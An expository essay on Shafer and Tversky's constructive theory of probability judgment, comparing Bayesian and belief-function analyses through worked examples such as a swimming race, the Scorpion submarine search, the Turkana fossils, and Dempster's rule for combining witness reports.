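Shafer and Tversky compare a theory of probability to a formal language. Its vocabulary is a scale of degrees, which can be numbers or phrases such as "fairly probable" and "practically certain". Its semantics consists of the canonical examples that give each degree its meaning and the devices that help people compare their evidence with those examples. Its syntax is the calculus, the rules for combining simple judgments into complex ones.

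The syntax of a probability language depends on its semantics. If 80 of the 100 balls are red, the other 20 are not, so anyone who compares her evidence with such a bag and gives 0.8 to one side must give 0.2 to the other. Additivity is therefore part of the Bayesian language. But suppose someone knows only that each of the 100 balls is red or blue, that at least 80 are red and that at least 5 are blue. If she takes the minimum chance of each color as her degree of belief, she gives 0.80 to red and 0.05 to blue, which sum to 0.85. The spectator who gave 0.80 to Curt's winning and 0.05 to his not winning could have been comparing her evidence with this second bag, in which case she was using the language of lower probabilities. In the language of belief functions, the standard examples are messages whose meaning depends on chance, such as the report of a witness with a known chance of being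 reliable.

We can't tell what a person's numbers mean until we know which language she is using. Two people may give identical sets of numbers, but if one compared her evidence with a message that may be unreliable and the other compared his with a bag whose contents are only partly known, they may draw different conclusions from the same new evidence.

Williams had also asked why degrees of belief should obey the rules for belief functions. Shafer answered that this was like asking why a language has the grammar it has. He could explain how the rules fit together, for example that Dempster's rule, which combines separate items of evidence, works only on belief functions. But such explanations are internal to the language, and he accepted that they do not rule out a better language.

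Shafer insisted, however, that a language must have canonical examples. The British statistician I. J. Good had proposed that a person imagine an additive probability distribution inside a black box and use her judgments to narrow down what it could be. If she thinks A more probable than B, she discards every distribution that makes A less probable than B. Good deliberately left open whether the distribution was a law of chance, a hidden state of opinion or something else. Shafer objected that this leaves her with no definite standard to compare her evidence with, so she can't be sure how to make even a judgment as simple as the one about A and B.

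The comparison with languages also explains why Shafer and Tversky didn't think people had to settle on one theory. They held that people can learn to use most of the theories effectively, though much depends on their skill and experience. The spectator can use a causal analysis of the race because she knows swimming and has watched Curt for several seasons, but the analysis would be worthless to someone who knew nothing about the sport or about him.

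### Construction and elicitation

Many Bayesians speak of eliciting a person's probabilities, which suggests that the numbers are already in her mind and the analyst only has to extract them without distortion. Shafer thought people's initial beliefs were too vague for that, and he considered it silly to argue about whether those beliefs are more like Bayesian probabilities or more like belief functions.

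*Weighing Evidence* (1983), an earlier version of Shafer and Tversky's joint article, describes a probability judgment as "a creation, not a discovery". It compares the judgment to a declaration of love, which helps to create a commitment as well as reporting a feeling, and to an experiment whose result isn't fixed in advance. The spectator's number will depend on which past races she remembers and which details she dwells on. On another afternoon she might recall a race in which Curt faded, and arrive at 0.7. If she were reporting a fixed, hidden number, at least one of her reports would be wrong. On the constructive view, both numbers may result from careful thought, though a critic can fairly ask whether the race she remembered should have made that much difference. If she reasons well, her final number also replaces her initial hunch, so she needn't worry if the two disagree.

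### Comparing whole analyses

If no language is compulsory, people need a way to choose one. Shafer took his test from Tversky, who said that we should compare individual analyses. We take a real problem, analyse it as well as we can in each language, and see which analysis gives more insight into the evidence. One theory is better than another only if it does better in most such examples. Shafer and Tversky ask which analysis is most "cogent, insightful, thorough, and reliable". They judge the reasoning because they often can't check the answer, whereas surveyors can test a method on a plot of land whose dimensions they already know.

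Shafer required each analysis to be complete, meaning that it begins with an ordinary description of the person's actual evidence. Otherwise, someone may have to use one theory to solve a problem already stated in another theory's terms. For example, a critic might describe a set of possible chance laws whose lower probabilities do not form a belief function, and conclude that belief functions are inadequate. Shafer replied that in a real problem nobody simply knows that one of those laws is the true one. Choosing the set is the first step of a lower-probability analysis, and someone who preferred belief functions might start differently from the same evidence.

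Shafer's study of his Kansas house provides a worked case. The two candidates for the original building were a section with a concrete floor and a section with an oak floor. Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, sets out his analyses in both languages. He had five items of evidence:

- The partition between the two sections had probably once been an outside wall.
- The concrete under the partition seemed to be part of the concrete floor.
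- The footing under the oak floor seemed too weak for an outside wall.
- Stubs in the attic might have been rafters over the concrete section.
- A neighbour thought that the original building had been the office of a quarry.

These sentences only summarise the evidence, which included what Shafer saw, what he remembered of similar buildings and how reliable the neighbour seemed. He had first published the case in *Two Theories of Probability*, where he compared it to Bernoulli's examples. In those examples, each item of evidence draws on a different small world of experience.

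For the belief-function analysis, he scored each item by how strongly it supported the conclusion it pointed to. The scores, in list order, were 0.80, 0.98, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.08. Combining them gave a degree of belief of 0.98 that the concrete section came first.

The Bayesian analysis needed more numbers. Shafer distinguished seven possible histories of the house and had to give each a probability before considering most of the evidence. He had no better basis for these probabilities than the first item of evidence, so he used that alone. He gave 0.32 to each of the three histories in which the partition had been an outside wall and 0.01 to each of the other four. Then he judged how much more likely each remaining item was under the histories it favoured than under the rest. He chose a factor of 100 for the concrete under the partition, 2 for the footing, 100 for the attic stubs and 1.5 for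 the neighbour's opinion. He reports the answer as 0.98 again, but the figures in his table add up to more than 0.999.

Both analyses strongly favour the concrete section, so we have to compare their steps. Both treat the items of evidence as independent in some sense. The Bayesian analysis also requires splitting probability evenly among three histories and among four others, and Shafer had little evidence for either split. This gives the belief-function analysis a modest advantage, but a Bayesian could reply that the even splits hardly affect the answer. One house is also far too few to be a preponderance of examples. Shafer did both analyses himself, and he had developed the theory of belief functions. In 1981 he cited only one other complete belief-function analysis, a study of reliability that he had written with A. M. Breipohl.

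### Does the comparison need a common measure?

Shafer and Tversky compare weighing evidence to using a pan balance. But a balance works because the egg and the brass weight both have mass before anyone puts them on the pans. If the spectator's evidence is as strong as knowledge of the bag, then each presumably had a certain strength before she compared them, and she seems to have discovered a quantity rather than constructed one. A Bayesian could add that if all evidence has an exact place on the scale, everyone should have exact degrees of belief.

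The best reply is that people can compare things without measuring them. A teacher can see that an essay is closer in quality to last year's B essay than to last year's A essay, without supposing that quality is a quantity like weight. Similarly, the spectator finds her evidence more like one canonical example than like others. She may also find no good match. Shafer and Tversky remark that Savage's axioms assume, in effect, that every problem can be successfully compared with a scale of known chances. Suppes argued in *The Measurement of Belief* that the structural axioms in such theories, which yield exact measurement, are not axioms of pure rationality.

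This answers the objection, but it makes the numbers less precise. If the spectator can tell only that her evidence is closer to one bag than to another, she shouldn't take the second decimal place of her answer seriously. The reply also leaves the idea of strength unexplained. David Krantz, a psychologist who had worked with Tversky on the theory of measurement, pressed Shafer on whether that theory could account for the scale he was using. They discussed it for more than a decade, and Krantz eventually obtained some results with his students, but Shafer did not pursue the subject himself. The constructive view needs at least a rough notion of how much reason someone has to expect something, because without one the race and the bag would have nothing in common to compare.

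### Does a game of chance favour the Bayesian?

The canonical examples are games of chance, and chances are additive, but someone who compares her evidence with a game need not have additive degrees of belief. In the bag with at least 80 red balls and at least 5 blue ones, the chances of red and blue sum to 1, but she doesn't know what they are, and the numbers that describe her knowledge sum to less.

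If the spectator compares the race with the fully known bag, she credits herself with knowledge she doesn't have about Cowan. A Bayesian might answer that the fully known bag is still the proper standard and that the other is only an incomplete version of it. This is plausible for bags, because someone could look at the colours of the remaining 15 balls, but the race has no hidden contents to count. The partly known bag isn't a perfect match for the race either, since it implies that some definite chance governs the outcome.

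Shafer holds that Bayesian arguments and arguments from belief functions both rest on imperfect analogies with games of chance. A player in a game knows the order in which she will learn things, for example, whereas most people constantly receive information they had not planned for. The Bayesian language uses the game most directly, because the game's chances become the degrees of belief. That is a good reason to try it first, but it doesn't show that the resulting analysis will be better.

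### Bayesians who accept the comparison

People had long compared evidence with chance, and many of them did not oppose Bayesian methods. The French mathematicians Joseph Bertrand (1889) and Émile Borel (1924) explained probability judgments by comparison with devices such as urns of known composition. The statistician George Box wrote in 1980 that to adopt a Bayesian distribution is to say that random sampling from it would adequately calibrate one's current belief. Shafer and Tversky find the same idea in Savage. Raiffa also combined a constructive approach with a single Bayesian ideal.

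Shafer and Tversky object that Box's wording suggests a well-structured set of beliefs that exists before the comparison and needs only calibrating. This objection doesn't affect Raiffa, who could reply that beliefs must satisfy the Bayesian rules even if we construct them, just as a new house must meet the building code. Construction is therefore compatible with the Bayesian norm. To reject the norm, a constructive theorist also has to show that the arguments for it fail, whether they start from betting, preference, accuracy or consistent reasoning. Shafer and Tversky wrote that their view does not imply that all probability languages have equal normative claims, and that it "leaves open the possibility" that none of them has priority.

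## Designs for probability judgment, and whether every judgment needs one

Choosing a probability language is only a small part of making a probability judgment. If the spectator at the swim meet decides to be a Bayesian, she knows that her probabilities must be additive and how to calculate some of them from others, but not which ones to think about first. Shafer and Tversky use the term "design" for a plan that settles this by specifying which simpler questions to ask, what evidence to use for each, and how to combine the answers.

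Their first example involves no probabilities. Suppose we want to estimate how many eggs the United States produces each day, using only what we already know. We could guess how many chickens there are and multiply by the number of eggs the average chicken lays in a day. Or we could guess how many people there are, multiply by the number of eggs the average person eats in a day, and add something for waste and exports. With perfect inputs, both calculations would give the right answer. Most of us will do much better with the second, because we know roughly how many Americans there are and how often people eat eggs, but have no idea how many chickens there are. A poultry economist might do better with the first.

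Shafer and Tversky compare this choice to planning a land survey. A surveyor can measure many different angles and lengths. She chooses among them by how accurately she can measure each one and how well they will together fix the shape of the plot. In the 1983 version of their article, Shafer and Tversky change the egg example to ask how probable it is that the country produces more than 100 million eggs a day. To answer that, we need a probability language as well as a design.

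### Judging from all the evidence

In what Shafer and Tversky call a total-evidence design, every number a person supplies rests on everything she knows. Their swimming example is based on a real race. The woman who watched it reasoned without numbers at the time and added them afterwards. She wanted to know whether Curt, one of the swimmers, would win, but her knowledge was about the way long races unfold. So she asked whether he would keep up his pace, soon slow down, or collapse near the end, and then how likely he was to win in each case.

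She gave 0.8 to his keeping up the pace, because he was a steady swimmer with good reasons to have trained hard. (This is not the 0.8 that earlier examples gave to his winning.) If he did keep it up, Cowan would hardly have the energy to catch him, so she gave him a 0.95 probability of winning in that case. She gave 0.15 to his slowing down, which would mean that he had deliberately spent his best energy early, and then it was a toss-up. The remaining 0.05 went to his having misjudged his pace and collapsing. Cowan might then be too far back to profit, or might notice too late, so she gave Curt 0.7. The probability that he wins is therefore

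0.8 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.87.

The design works because most of her evidence is irrelevant to most of the questions, even though each number depends in principle on all of it. To judge whether Curt would still win after slowing down, for example, she can ignore his training and think only about Cowan.

A second design treats Cowan separately. Cowan could catch Curt without speeding up only if Curt slowed down by 3%, so the design distinguishes smaller slowdowns from larger ones. The figures inside the table are the probabilities that Curt wins.

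| | Cowan can speed up (0.10) | Cowan can only keep his pace (0.70) | Cowan can't keep his pace (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt keeps his pace (0.85) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Curt slows by less than 3% (0.03) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Curt slows by 3% or more (0.07) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Curt collapses (0.05) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Each cell's weight is the probability of its row times the probability of its column. The top left cell, for example, contributes 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.0425. The twelve contributions sum to about 0.88.

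Multiplying the row and column probabilities requires judging that what Cowan can do is independent of what Curt will do. Shafer and Tversky defend this judgment by saying that Curt had probably trained for the championships and was unlikely to know Cowan well enough to have started fast because of him. They estimate Cowan's probabilities by treating him as a swimmer picked at random from the league, where perhaps one in five has to slow down in the second half of a race this long and one in ten has enough energy left to speed up.

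They thought the second design made better use of what they knew about Cowan, but they were less comfortable with the figures inside the table, some of which they called "pure speculation". We can work out how much the speculation matters. The four cells with a 1.0 contribute 0.792 to the answer, and the two with a 0.0 contribute nothing. The other six have a combined weight of 0.152, so the answer will lie between 0.792 and 0.944 whatever probabilities we put in them. Curt is the favourite throughout that range, but the second decimal place of 0.88 comes from guesswork.

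Some total-evidence designs don't follow a chain of causes. A mechanic diagnosing a car that won't start may divide the possible faults by system, such as fuel and ignition, and then list specific defects under each. These divisions match the way he remembers past repairs, so he can more easily judge how often each fault occurs. An expert who wants the probability that a project will be finished within seven years can first ask how many similar projects were ever finished, and then how long the finished ones took. Asking only one easy question about each project on the first pass lets him search his memory more thoroughly.

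### Holding some of the evidence back

In a conditioning design, a person first constructs probabilities without using some of the evidence, and then conditions on that evidence. The evidence left out may not exist yet, as when the US Navy searched for the wreck of the submarine Scorpion from June to October 1968, in an area about 20 miles square southwest of the Azores. The Navy's experts wrote nine scenarios for the disaster, judged how probable each was, and allowed for their uncertainty about the submarine's course, speed and position. A computer simulation turned these judgments into a probability for each of about 400 cells of sea floor. The Navy planned to search the most probable cells first, and whenever a search found nothing, the experts could condition on that failure.

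Suppose a cell had a probability of 0.10 of containing the wreck, and the cameras and sonar would detect a wreck there with probability 0.8. After a fruitless search, the cell's weight falls to 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, while the weight for everywhere else stays at 0.90, so the cell's new probability is 0.02/0.92, or about 0.02. The experts turned out to have overestimated their equipment. If the true probability of detection had been 0.5, the cell's new probability should have been 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, more than twice as much. The searchers still found the Scorpion on 28 October.

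More often a person already has all her evidence and must decide which part to set aside for the moment. Shafer and Tversky's example is a 1978 *Scientific American* article by Alan Walker and Richard Leakey about fossils found east of Lake Turkana in Kenya. The skulls were between one and two million years old and came in three forms. One was robust, with massive jaws and a small brain. Another was more slender, with a brain of similar size. The third was *Homo erectus*, with small jaws and a large brain. All three forms lived at the same time, and Walker and Leakey wanted to know how many species they represented.

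Some theorists held that two species of early human could not coexist once one of them had acquired culture, which favoured a single species. The other evidence favoured more than one. The forms seemed too different to be variants of one species, and some pairs seemed too different even to be its males and females. Nobody had found the robust or the slender form in Java and China, where *Homo erectus* was abundant.

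A total-evidence design did not look promising here. Most of the evidence doesn't describe causes that would produce one species or three, and nobody has seen many similar cases. So Shafer and Tversky treated the theoretical argument as old evidence and the rest as new, and used Bayes's theorem in a form that compares two hypotheses at a time:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)].

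The last ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more probable the new evidence would be under one hypothesis than under the other. The table compares every hypothesis with the three-species hypothesis and treats the differences between the forms and the gap in the Far East as independent under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Likelihood ratio for the differences | Likelihood ratio for the gap in the Far East | Final probability |
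|---|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Two: robust males with slender females, and *Homo erectus* | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Two: *Homo erectus* males with slender females, and the robust form | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Two: robust form with *Homo erectus*, and the slender form | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Three species | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

We get the last column by multiplying the other numbers in each row and dividing each product by their sum, which is about 0.125. The probability of the three-species hypothesis rises from 0.10 to 0.80. This agrees with Walker and Leakey, who had considered it the most probable hypothesis but gave no numbers.

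Shafer and Tversky had serious doubts about the inputs. The theoretical argument may justify 0.75 for a single species, but it gives no basis for dividing the other 0.25. One could split it equally among the four remaining hypotheses, or equally between "two species" and "three species". They chose a compromise. The first split would have lowered the final probability of three species to 0.67, and the second would have raised it to 0.86.

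They were also unsure what the likelihood ratios meant. They had written that the observed differences were a hundred times more probable if the forms were three species than if they were one. They wondered whether they had really judged this, or had first decided how strong the argument was and then expressed its strength as a ratio. At least the design required only ratios. They wrote that they would have been "totally at sea" if they had needed the probability that three extinct species would differ by this much. The Scorpion's searchers couldn't avoid such absolute probabilities, because they had to be ready for success as well as failure.

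Neither author was an expert on fossils, and they made the judgments by imagining themselves in Walker and Leakey's place. They pointed out that a design for their own evidence would have involved different questions, such as how sound the article's reasoning looked and how high *Scientific American*'s standards were.

In another of their examples, Gracchus is accused of murdering his friend Maevius, whose death brought him money he badly needed. There is some evidence that he secretly hated Maevius. The first step is to estimate, leaving out the murder itself, how probable it was that Gracchus would intend to kill Maevius. If the probability that he hated Maevius is 0.2, and the probability of the intention is 0.2 if he did and 0.01 if he didn't, the answer is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.048. The probability that anyone else intended it is only 0.001. After allowing for failed attempts, the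 probability is 0.03838 that Gracchus commits the murder and 0.00078 that someone else does. Conditioning on the fact that somebody murdered Maevius gives a probability of 0.03838/(0.03838 + 0.00078), or 0.98, that it was Gracchus. This analysis treats the murder as new evidence, although investigators would hardly have looked into Gracchus's feelings before they knew Maevius was dead.

Now suppose we know only that Maevius disappeared after someone saw him walking along a sea cliff, so we can no longer condition on his murder. Shafer and Tversky suggest judging directly, from all the evidence, how probable it is that somebody murdered him. If the answer is 0.95, we can keep the 0.98 from the earlier analysis as the probability that Gracchus did it if anyone did, and multiply the two to get 0.93 as the probability that Gracchus murdered him. They call this a Jeffrey design, after the philosopher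 Richard Jeffrey. It requires that the cliff sighting be evidence about whether there was a murder, but not about who committed it. If the witness had also seen Gracchus on the path, we could not keep the 0.98.

### Does a hunch have a design?

In a 1985 conference paper, *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, Shafer wrote that all probability judgment, Bayesian or not, "requires a design". This suggests an argument against the Bayesian norm:

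1. Every numerical analysis of evidence follows some design.
2. No theory of probability supplies the design.
3. Therefore no theory of probability is a norm for judgment.

The premise about analyses is plausible, because anyone who divides a question into parts has decided how to divide it. But people also judge probabilities without dividing the question. Someone may glance at the pool, say that Curt has about an 80% chance, and be unable to explain how she reached that number.

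Shafer and Tversky meant their concept of a design to cover analyses "made wholly in our heads", like that of the woman at the race, as well as those that use records and computers. The person who merely glanced, though, may not have done an analysis. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argued that people assess likelihoods with a few rules of thumb that reduce a hard question to simpler mental operations. So even a quick hunch may have a structure that resembles a design. But the person did not choose the structure and usually can't describe it, so she can't defend it or replace it with a better one, as we did when we stopped counting chickens.

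Logic also requires that some judgments lack designs. The first analysis of the race uses a probability of 0.95 that Curt wins if he keeps up his pace. If that number needed a design, so would the numbers used in that design, and the analysis would never end. Shafer acknowledged this in *Two Theories of Probability*, where he called probability judgments "in the last analysis, a product of intuition". He had given a degree of belief of 0.98 to his impression that a partition in his Kansas house rested on the concrete floor. He considered explaining the number by saying that 98% of such perceptions are right, but rejected this as a strained metaphor because there was no real collection of such perceptions to count.

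The claim that all probability judgment requires a design is therefore an exaggeration. We could save it by counting a hunch as a design with a single question, but then it would tell us almost nothing. The argument assumes only that anyone who analyses her evidence uses a design, and that the design ends in judgments she makes without one. This weaker premise still holds. Designs are useful because those final judgments are easier than the original question.

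### Can a theory of probability supply the design?

The rules of probability don't favour one design over another. The rule behind the first analysis of the race applies to any list of possibilities where exactly one must be true. Instead of asking whether Curt will keep up his pace, the spectator could ask whether Cowan had a good breakfast. The calculation would be just as correct, but it would be useless to her, since she knows nothing about his breakfast.

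Judgments of independence are a harder case. Given a complete set of probabilities, anyone can check whether two propositions are independent by seeing whether the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld considered this an advantage of Bayesian theory over belief functions, which leave the matter to intuition. Shafer replies in his memoir that a Bayesian relies on intuition just as much, because the judgment of independence helps create the argument. The second analysis of the race supports his reply. It had to treat the two swimmers as independent to get a complete set of probabilities, so nobody could use that set to test whether they were.

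Shafer thought that the choice of what to condition on was usually the most important one in a Bayesian analysis, and that a person might sensibly condition on only some of the facts and use the others to judge the probabilities. A Bayesian might object that his theory prescribes the same design for every problem, which is to start with a prior probability for everything and condition on all the evidence. Shafer's 1985 paper has a good reply. Suppose the spectator sets aside everything she knows about Curt so that she can condition on it later. She must then judge how probable it was that a future winner of this race would be so steady, would have looked so slow a few weeks ago, and would be losing to a freshman. She has more questions to answer than before, and she has set aside her best evidence for answering them.

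He noted that some theorists see no difficulty because they think she ought to have all the required probabilities, whether or not she can find evidence for them. But this requirement gives her no way to find the probabilities, so the premise that no theory supplies the design still holds.

### From design to the denial of a norm

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a Bayesian can agree that every analysis follows a design and that Bayesian theory doesn't supply it, and still require the results to be coherent. Similarly, the rules of logic don't determine which steps a mathematician should try in a proof, but the proof must still obey them.

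The two analyses of the race show why he might want to. Each is coherent on its own, but they are inconsistent with each other. The first gives Curt a 0.80 probability of keeping up his pace, and the second gives him 0.85. If he slows down, the first gives him a 0.5 probability of winning, while the figures in the second imply about 0.35. The totals of 0.87 and 0.88 are so close partly because these differences offset each other. Someone who accepted both analyses would hold two different degrees of belief in the same proposition, and a Bayesian would tell her to reconcile them.

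Tversky had worked on this problem with Lindley, a committed Bayesian. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) looked for systematic ways to make incoherent judgments coherent. They compared the task to surveying, where a surveyor must reconcile bearings taken on an object from several places.

A constructive theorist can accept much of this. If the spectator offers both analyses as Bayesian ones, based on the same evidence, the mismatch is a reason to look at the evidence again. But coherence doesn't determine whether she should change the 0.80 or the 0.85. It is also a weak test of quality, because someone who knew nothing about swimming could fill in all twelve cells at random and the result would be coherent as long as the probabilities in the margins summed to 1.

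The more important disagreement concerns results in other languages. A belief-function analysis can start from the same numbers for Curt and Cowan and end with degrees of belief in their winning that sum to less than 1. The Bayesian requirement would rule out that result, but anyone defending the requirement has to show that every degree of belief must be additive, whatever standard examples it came from. Facts about design don't help either side argue this point, so both have to return to the arguments for additivity.

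So the argument from design does not fully support its conclusion. It shows that no theory of probability is a complete guide to judgment, since two people can obey the same theory and produce analyses of very different quality. It does not show whether people must obey the theory where it does give guidance. Shafer and Tversky set that question aside in their 1983 version because it seemed premature to prescribe a tool before anyone understood how well it worked and for what purposes. That is a good reason not to recommend Bayesian methods for every problem, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that additivity is a matter of consistency, because he doesn't believe that consistency has to be justified by examples.

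The argument counts more heavily against a stronger kind of Bayesianism, which holds that the theory describes how evidence determines belief. Shafer argued in *Two Theories of Probability* that people mostly can't anticipate their evidence, so they have no earlier probability distribution to condition on it, and that constructing a suitable one afterwards is usually impossible too. He concluded that in practice Bayesians use the rules of probability, mainly Bayes's theorem, to organise the judgments they make once they have the evidence, rather than to condition on it. Such a method has to be defended by how well it organises judgments, and in that respect he thought Bayesian theory and belief functions were on a par.

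### Who designs the argument when a machine computes it?

Design became a practical question in the early 1980s, when builders of expert systems took an interest in belief functions. An expert system is a program that applies specialist knowledge to problems such as diagnosing an infection. Many of these programs consisted of "if this, then that" rules, and programmers liked being able to add or delete a rule without rewriting the rest. Shafer pointed out in a 1985 paper that a Bayesian analysis doesn't allow this, because its design fixes exactly which probabilities it needs. If we remove one of the conditional probabilities from the analysis of the race, for example, we can no longer calculate the answer.

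Two well-known systems compromised. PROSPECTOR, which assessed sites for mineral deposits, used rules that were only partly Bayesian and limited how programmers could change them. MYCIN, which advised on infections, attached "certainty factors" to its conclusions and combined them by its own rules, which turned out to be close to those for belief functions. Bayesians could claim some of this work, because Schocken and Kleindorfer showed in *Artificial Intelligence Dialects of the Bayesian Belief Revision Language* that important versions of certainty factors and of simple belief functions were equivalent to each other and to a special case of Bayesian inference.

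Belief functions allow more freedom than Bayesian designs, since a programmer can add or remove an item of evidence if it is independent of the others. But somebody still has to judge that it is independent or design a more complicated analysis, so Shafer considered the advantage one of degree. He expected Bayesian designs to suit systems that repeatedly face the same kind of problem under constant conditions, and belief functions to suit systems that must combine unrelated kinds of experience in unusual cases. He thought that in both kinds of system the machine carried out a design that people had made. Human judgment, in his view, was flexible because people can design such arguments as well as carry them out, and he called developing this capacity the deepest challenge that probability posed for artificial intelligence.

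Shafer (1987), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, in turn challenged statisticians to explain how they design their own arguments. Lindley answered in the same issue of *Statistical Science* that probability could do anything the alternatives could do, and do it better. Even if he was right, a programmer who chose the language of probability would still have to decide which questions the program should ask.

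Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, were a better answer. Each is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows showing which quantities depend directly on which others. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. The second analysis of the race makes a small network, with one node for what Curt does, one for what Cowan can do, and arrows from both to a third node for whether Curt wins. There is no arrow between the two swimmers because the analysis treats them as independent. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations of values, so a complete list of probabilities would require 23 separate numbers, since all 24 must sum to 1. The network needs only 17: three for Curt, two for Cowan, and twelve for Curt's chance of winning, one for each combination of the swimmers' values.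 The difference grows quickly as the network gets larger.

Networks gave programmers much of the flexibility they wanted, since they could revise one table without changing the others and still get coherent results. This weakens the complaint that Bayesian designs are too rigid for a machine, but it doesn't settle the choice of language. Shafer recalls that he and his colleague Prakash Shenoy had worked out a similar scheme for belief functions that included Pearl's as a special case. A network is also a precisely specified design, so someone has to decide which nodes and arrows to include.

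At first people made those decisions in advance. According to *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks*, the earliest applications were in fields with a small, fixed set of variables, where one network could serve for every problem. In the 1990s researchers wrote programs that built a new network for each problem. The program in that paper uses a store of network fragments to assemble the smallest network that can answer the question. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* applied a similar idea to understanding ordinary language, where the complete network would in theory be infinite, so the program must build only the small part that matters.

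These programs partly meet Shafer's challenge, because they choose which variables to consider and how to connect them, which is a large part of design. But people wrote the fragments and the rules for combining them, just as a person who uses the project expert's two questions borrows part of the design. The programs' builders also had to supplement the probability calculus with a store of knowledge and a method of searching it, which supports the premise that a theory of probability doesn't supply the design.

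*Integrating Model Construction and Evaluation* comes closest to a Bayesian answer to that premise. Its program calculates an approximate result from each partly built network, so it has an answer to report whenever time runs out. The paper suggests that this would make it easier to treat building the network as a problem for decision theory, with the program extending the network only when the expected improvement was worth the delay. Bayesian theory would then guide the choice of design. But the program would need probabilities for how much a larger network would improve its answer, and someone would have to design the analysis that produced them.

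## A non-Bayesian method: belief functions

The constructive view would matter little in practice without a usable alternative to the Bayesian language. Shafer and Tversky offered belief functions as one. A person using them judges probabilities about the reliability or meaning of her evidence, not about the facts themselves.

### Witnesses and coded messages

Shafer gives the example of Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, 90% of witnesses like her are reliable. If she is reliable, a tree has fallen on the car. If she isn't, he learns nothing from her report, since even an unreliable witness may happen to be right. So his degree of belief that a tree fell on the car is 0.9, and his degree of belief that none did is 0. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that she is unreliable, and it supports neither conclusion.

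In general, we begin with a frame, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. We divide a total of 1 among propositions about which possibility that is. The share that goes to a proposition A is its mass, m(A), and it measures the support that the evidence gives to A and to nothing more specific. No mass is negative, and a contradiction gets none. The degree of belief in A is the mass of A plus the masses of all the other propositions that imply it:

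Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that implies A.

In Betty's case, m(tree) is 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to "tree or no tree", which is the whole frame. If all the mass falls on single possibilities, the degrees of belief are additive, so every Bayesian distribution on a finite frame is also a belief function.

A witness supports one proposition, but some evidence could mean any of several things. Shafer compares such evidence to a message in a randomly chosen code. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) gives a small example. A spy reports that the enemy will attack at dawn, that it won't, or that she couldn't find out. She uses one of two codes, chosen at random with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. We receive the word "banana", which in the first code means that she couldn't find out and in the second means that there will be no attack. So "no attack" has a mass of 2/3, and the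 whole frame has the other 1/3. Our degree of belief is 2/3 that there will be no attack and 0 that there will be one.

With enough codes, a message like this can produce any belief function. Real evidence seldom comes in a random code, but the story, like the bag of balls, is only a standard of comparison.

### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines belief functions that rest on independent evidence. Suppose a second witness, Sally, has a 0.8 chance of being reliable, independent of whether Betty is. If Sally also reports a fallen tree, the two reports provide no evidence only if both women are unreliable, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The degree of belief that a tree fell therefore rises to 0.98. When two witnesses with reliabilities s and t agree, the degree of belief in what they report is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t).

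Now suppose Sally says that no tree fell. The two women can't both be reliable, so we rule that case out and divide the other chances by their total, 0.28.

| | Chance before we compare the reports | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both reliable | 0.72 | 0 |
| Only Betty reliable | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Only Sally reliable | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Neither reliable | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The degree of belief that a tree fell is now 0.64, and the degree of belief that no tree fell is 0.29. The general formula for the first is s(1 − t)/(1 − st).

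The full rule does the same for any two belief functions. We multiply each mass in the first by each mass in the second and give the product to the proposition that both are true. We then discard the products that belong to contradictions and divide the rest by their total. (Conditioning on a known fact is the special case in which the second function puts all its mass on that fact.)

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected Dempster's rule in *Dissonance and Consistency according to Shackle and Shafer* (1981), which discusses a criminal case from Shafer's first book. A friend's alibi alone would support the defendant's innocence to degree 0.1, and circumstantial evidence alone would support his guilt to degree 0.9. Dempster's rule combines these to give 0.89 for guilt and 0.01 for innocence. Levi took a positive degree of belief in a proposition to mean that the person believes it, and he objected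 that nobody should believe both that a man is guilty and that he is innocent. He added that Shafer had given no argument for the rule beyond pointing out that evidence does conflict.

Levi's first objection doesn't apply if the numbers measure support. Someone who gives 0.64 to the tree and 0.29 to no tree believes only that one witness is more likely to be trustworthy than the other. The second was fair when he made it, but Shafer answered it by deriving the rule from two independently coded messages, as in the table above.

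### The race again

The belief-function analysis of the swimming race uses numbers from the second Bayesian analysis. The spectator now treats her figures for what Curt will do and what Cowan can do as the masses of two independent messages.

Curt must win if he keeps his pace (0.85) or slows by less than 3% (0.03), while Cowan can only keep his own pace (0.70) or can't keep it (0.20). The degree of belief that Curt wins is therefore

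(0.85 + 0.03) × (0.70 + 0.20) = 0.792.

Cowan must win if Curt slows by 3% or more (0.07) and Cowan can speed up (0.10) or keep his pace (0.70), so the degree of belief that Cowan will win is 0.07 × (0.10 + 0.70) = 0.056. The degrees of belief for Curt and Cowan are close to the 0.8 and 0.05 that a Bayesian would have told the spectator to correct.

The remaining 0.152 belongs to the cases, such as Curt's collapsing, in which the Bayesian analysis required a guess about how likely he was to win. Those guesses raised his total by about 0.084, to 0.88. The spectator can leave the guesses out of the belief-function analysis, and she can add evidence about what happens after a collapse if she later finds some.

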